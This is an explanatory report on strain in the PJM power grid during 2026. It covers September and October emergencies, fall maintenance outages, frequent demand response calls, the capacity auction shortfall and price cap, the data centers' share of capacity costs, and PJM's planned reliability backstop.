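The Energy Department combined its permit waiver and its authorization for backup generators in a single order this time. Only 23 generating units ran beyond their permit limits, compared with 94 in the earlier heat wave, but their combined capacity was about 5.5 GW, up from 3.25 GW.

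### Two hot spells in September

*PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) announced the alerts that make up EEA 1 for September 1. Load peaked that day at 152,518 MW, according to PJM's September 3 update. PJM called pre-emergency demand response in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones, around Chicago, and in American Electric Power's territory. Storms held the next day's peak to 141,533 MW.

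The region had enough plants on September 1, but full transmission lines kept some of their power from reaching customers, especially around Washington and in Maryland and Virginia. *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) also attributes the strain to exports to neighbors in the south and west, where it was even hotter. PJM was selling power elsewhere while paying customers to use less, but it relies on the same neighbors when it is short itself.

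From September 15 to 18, load peaked just under 127,000 MW. But plant owners had begun their autumn maintenance, and 37,916 MW of capacity, about a fifth of the total, was out of service by September 18. PJM called on demand response again, earlier in the day than it had on September 1.

### An emergency at 112,000 MW

On the afternoon of October 13, PJM expected peaks of 112,447 MW that day and 113,312 MW the next. Those peaks would be ordinary in summer, but about 61,000 MW of capacity, a third of the fleet, was out of service. *Operations Update* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that PJM called pre-emergency demand response, took back non-firm exports and recalled plants from maintenance.

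Adding load and outages gives a rough idea of how much of PJM's capacity of about 180 GW was in use or unavailable on each day:

| Day | Peak load (GW) | Outages (GW) | Sum (GW) | Demand response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | 162.2 | 18.4 | 180.6 | All customers |
| July 15 | 159.0 | 17.7 (high for July 14–17) | 176.7 | None listed |
| September 1 | 152.5 | 15.5 (August 31) | 168.0 | Five zones |
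| September 17 | 127.0 | 37.9 (September 18) | 164.9 | Called, zones not given |
| October 13 | 112.4 (forecast) | 61.0 | 173.4 | Pre-emergency |

July 2 was the tightest day by this measure. The sum for that day exceeds 180 GW because wind and solar were producing more than PJM counts on. On the two September days, PJM nominally had 12 to 15 GW to spare, which supports its explanation that transmission was the main problem.

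October 13 was different because PJM had little spare generation anywhere. The table shows about 6.8 GW to spare. Solar makes up 4.8 GW of PJM's capacity count and produces nothing after sunset, so at the same load only about 2 GW would remain in the evening, less than the 3.5 GW PJM wants in reserve. Souder writes that PJM had already brought back about 10 GW of plants, and without them it would have been short even in daylight.

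### Why the maintenance seasons have become risky

Owners overhaul plants and lines in spring and fall, when mild weather used to leave plenty of spare capacity. The fall maintenance season runs from mid-September to early December. Unplanned outages in mid-October came to about 15,000 MW, roughly the same as at the July 1 peak. Almost all the other outages were for planned maintenance or construction, so most of the shortage came from scheduled work.

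PJM could have refused more of the maintenance outages, but a plant that skips its overhaul is more likely to fail in January. "We can't simply defer them indefinitely," Dajewski told PJM's operating committee.

The longer hot and cold seasons that Souder describes leave fewer safe days for the work. The steady load of data centers also makes up a larger share of demand in mild months. They draw about 11,000 MW, nearly a tenth of an October peak of 112,000 MW.

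Transmission construction is a third difficulty because much of the work replaces or upgrades existing lines, which crews usually have to take out of service first. Projects meant to relieve the grid can therefore strain it further in spring and fall until they are finished.

### Fifteen days of demand response in two years

By mid-October, PJM had called on demand response on nine days in 2026, including July 2 and 3 and October 13 and 14. Souder counts 15 such days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight from 2015 to 2024, or about nine times as many per year.

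The count measures how often PJM calls on customers to cut their electricity use, but not how large a cut it needs. It treats July 2, when aggregators expected cuts of more than 6,000 MW, the same as a day when PJM needed a few hundred megawatts to relieve one group of lines. Some of the increase could also be because dispatchers have become more willing to make small, local calls. Even so, a customer who signed up ten years ago expecting to be called less than once a year now has a very different commitment.

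The October order was the ninth time in 2026 that the Energy Department had let PJM direct data centers to use backup generators, but PJM had not used that authority.

*PJM Winter Outlook* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), published on November 5, still reports 15 days of demand response and no use of the backup generators. It compares those 15 days with eight in the previous eight years, probably a slip for ten. News outlets do not seem to have reported any further emergency in PJM in November or the first days of December.

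PJM expects demand to peak at about 147,500 MW this winter, which would beat its winter record of 143,700 MW from January 2025. Its 182,426 MW of capacity is ample if plants run well, and PJM expects to meet even a peak of 152,200 MW with demand response. But about 46,000 MW of generation was out during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The same outages at this winter's expected peak would leave PJM about 11,000 MW short before any exports, more than its demand response could cover.

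### The July 14 capacity auction

In its capacity auctions for future years, PJM looks for the cheapest offers from power plants and demand response customers that together meet its capacity target. Suppliers receive a set price per megawatt per day, and utilities recover the cost from their customers.

The auction on July 14 was for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. PJM bought 138,318 MW at the highest price allowed, $325 per megawatt-day (PJM, 2026). Utilities that arrange their own capacity added 10,864 MW. The total was 6,831 MW, or about 4 percent, below PJM's requirement. These figures discount each plant's output for expected failures, so they are not comparable with the 180 GW of operational capacity.

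The previous auction had also fallen short, by about 6,500 MW. PJM sets its requirement so that supply should run short about once in ten years. Missing that requirement makes a shortage more likely but does not mean there will be blackouts. The reserve margin for 2028/2029 is 14.7 percent, against a target of 20 percent.

High capacity prices have so far attracted few new plants. The price was $28.92 for 2024/2025, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), and has since risen more than elevenfold. Yet the July auction drew only 525 MW of new supply, including upgrades to existing plants, and the amount of demand response PJM bought fell by 277 MW.

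One disputed cause is the price cap. Without it, the price would have been nearly $555 and the total cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, Utility Dive reports. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told the outlet that new plants need much more than $325 to pay for themselves. The trade group for independent power producers pointed to slow permits and grid connections. If those are the main obstacles, a higher price would mostly have brought existing plants more money, at least in the short run.

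### How much did data centers add to the cost?

Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them.

The monitor estimates how much data centers added to the cost of each auction by comparing the actual cost with what it would have been if the load forecast had included no data centers. In the December 2025 auction, data centers that are still only planned accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers, Utility Dive reports. If developers cancel many of these projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of demand that never arrived.

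PJM (2025) attributed to data centers nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in its forecast for the December auction.

A reply in Utility Dive to one of the monitor's earlier reports puts more of the blame on supply. It argues that changing rules, including those for how much capacity PJM credits to each plant, have discouraged investors, and that the monitor's scenarios assume a market in which supply responds to price. The objection is reasonable, since the same data centers would have raised prices much less if enough new plants had been built. But it does not refute the monitor's calculation, which estimates how much data centers added to capacity costs given the supply on offer. Monitoring Analytics (2026) itself says that data centers did not cause the whole rise in those costs.

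### The planned remedies

PJM's main short-term remedy is the "reliability backstop", a one-time purchase of new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years. PJM originally aimed to buy 6,831 MW, the shortfall in the July auction. It had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21 and choose among them by early December, according to its *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026).

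On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that the commission was mainly concerned about who would pay. On October 8, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the supply they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

PJM filed an amended plan on October 29. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) gives the new timetable, with offers accepted from March 1 to 28, 2027, and results released on May 10. PJM would pay up to $555 per megawatt-day on average, about what the July auction would have cost without the cap. It would divide the cost among zones based on how much their large loads grow between the summer peak of 2026 and 2028/2029. FERC had apparently not ruled on the amended plan by early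 December.

PJM will recalculate the purchase target, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think it could be as low as 630 MW because utilities have cut their forecasts for large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If they are right, most of the projected shortfall for 2028/2029 came from load that utilities no longer expect. That would support critics who call PJM's long-range forecasts speculative, but it would not change the balance of supply and demand on July 2, which reflected actual load.

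The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects to how such plans share the cost. It argues in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that each data center should sign a contract directly with a new power plant, so that nobody else pays if either one fails. Otherwise, it warns, other customers become "a free source of insurance for data centers". PJM's amended plan would instead charge the companies that supply power in each zone, and those companies would have to recover the money from their customers. PJM is also helping large customers find suppliers for private contracts, and any capacity they buy this way would reduce the backstop.

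To speed up grid connections, PJM has shortened its studies of new plants and opened a temporary fast track for up to ten large projects with state backing. It also wants a "connect and manage" rule, under which new data centers could join the grid sooner if they agreed to cut their use when supply is short. In July it planned to send that proposal to FERC within weeks. Souder does not expect the plants and lines PJM needs to arrive "in the immediate future", and he expects more emergency steps until they do. PJM has scheduled its next capacity auction, covering 2029/2030, for December 2026.
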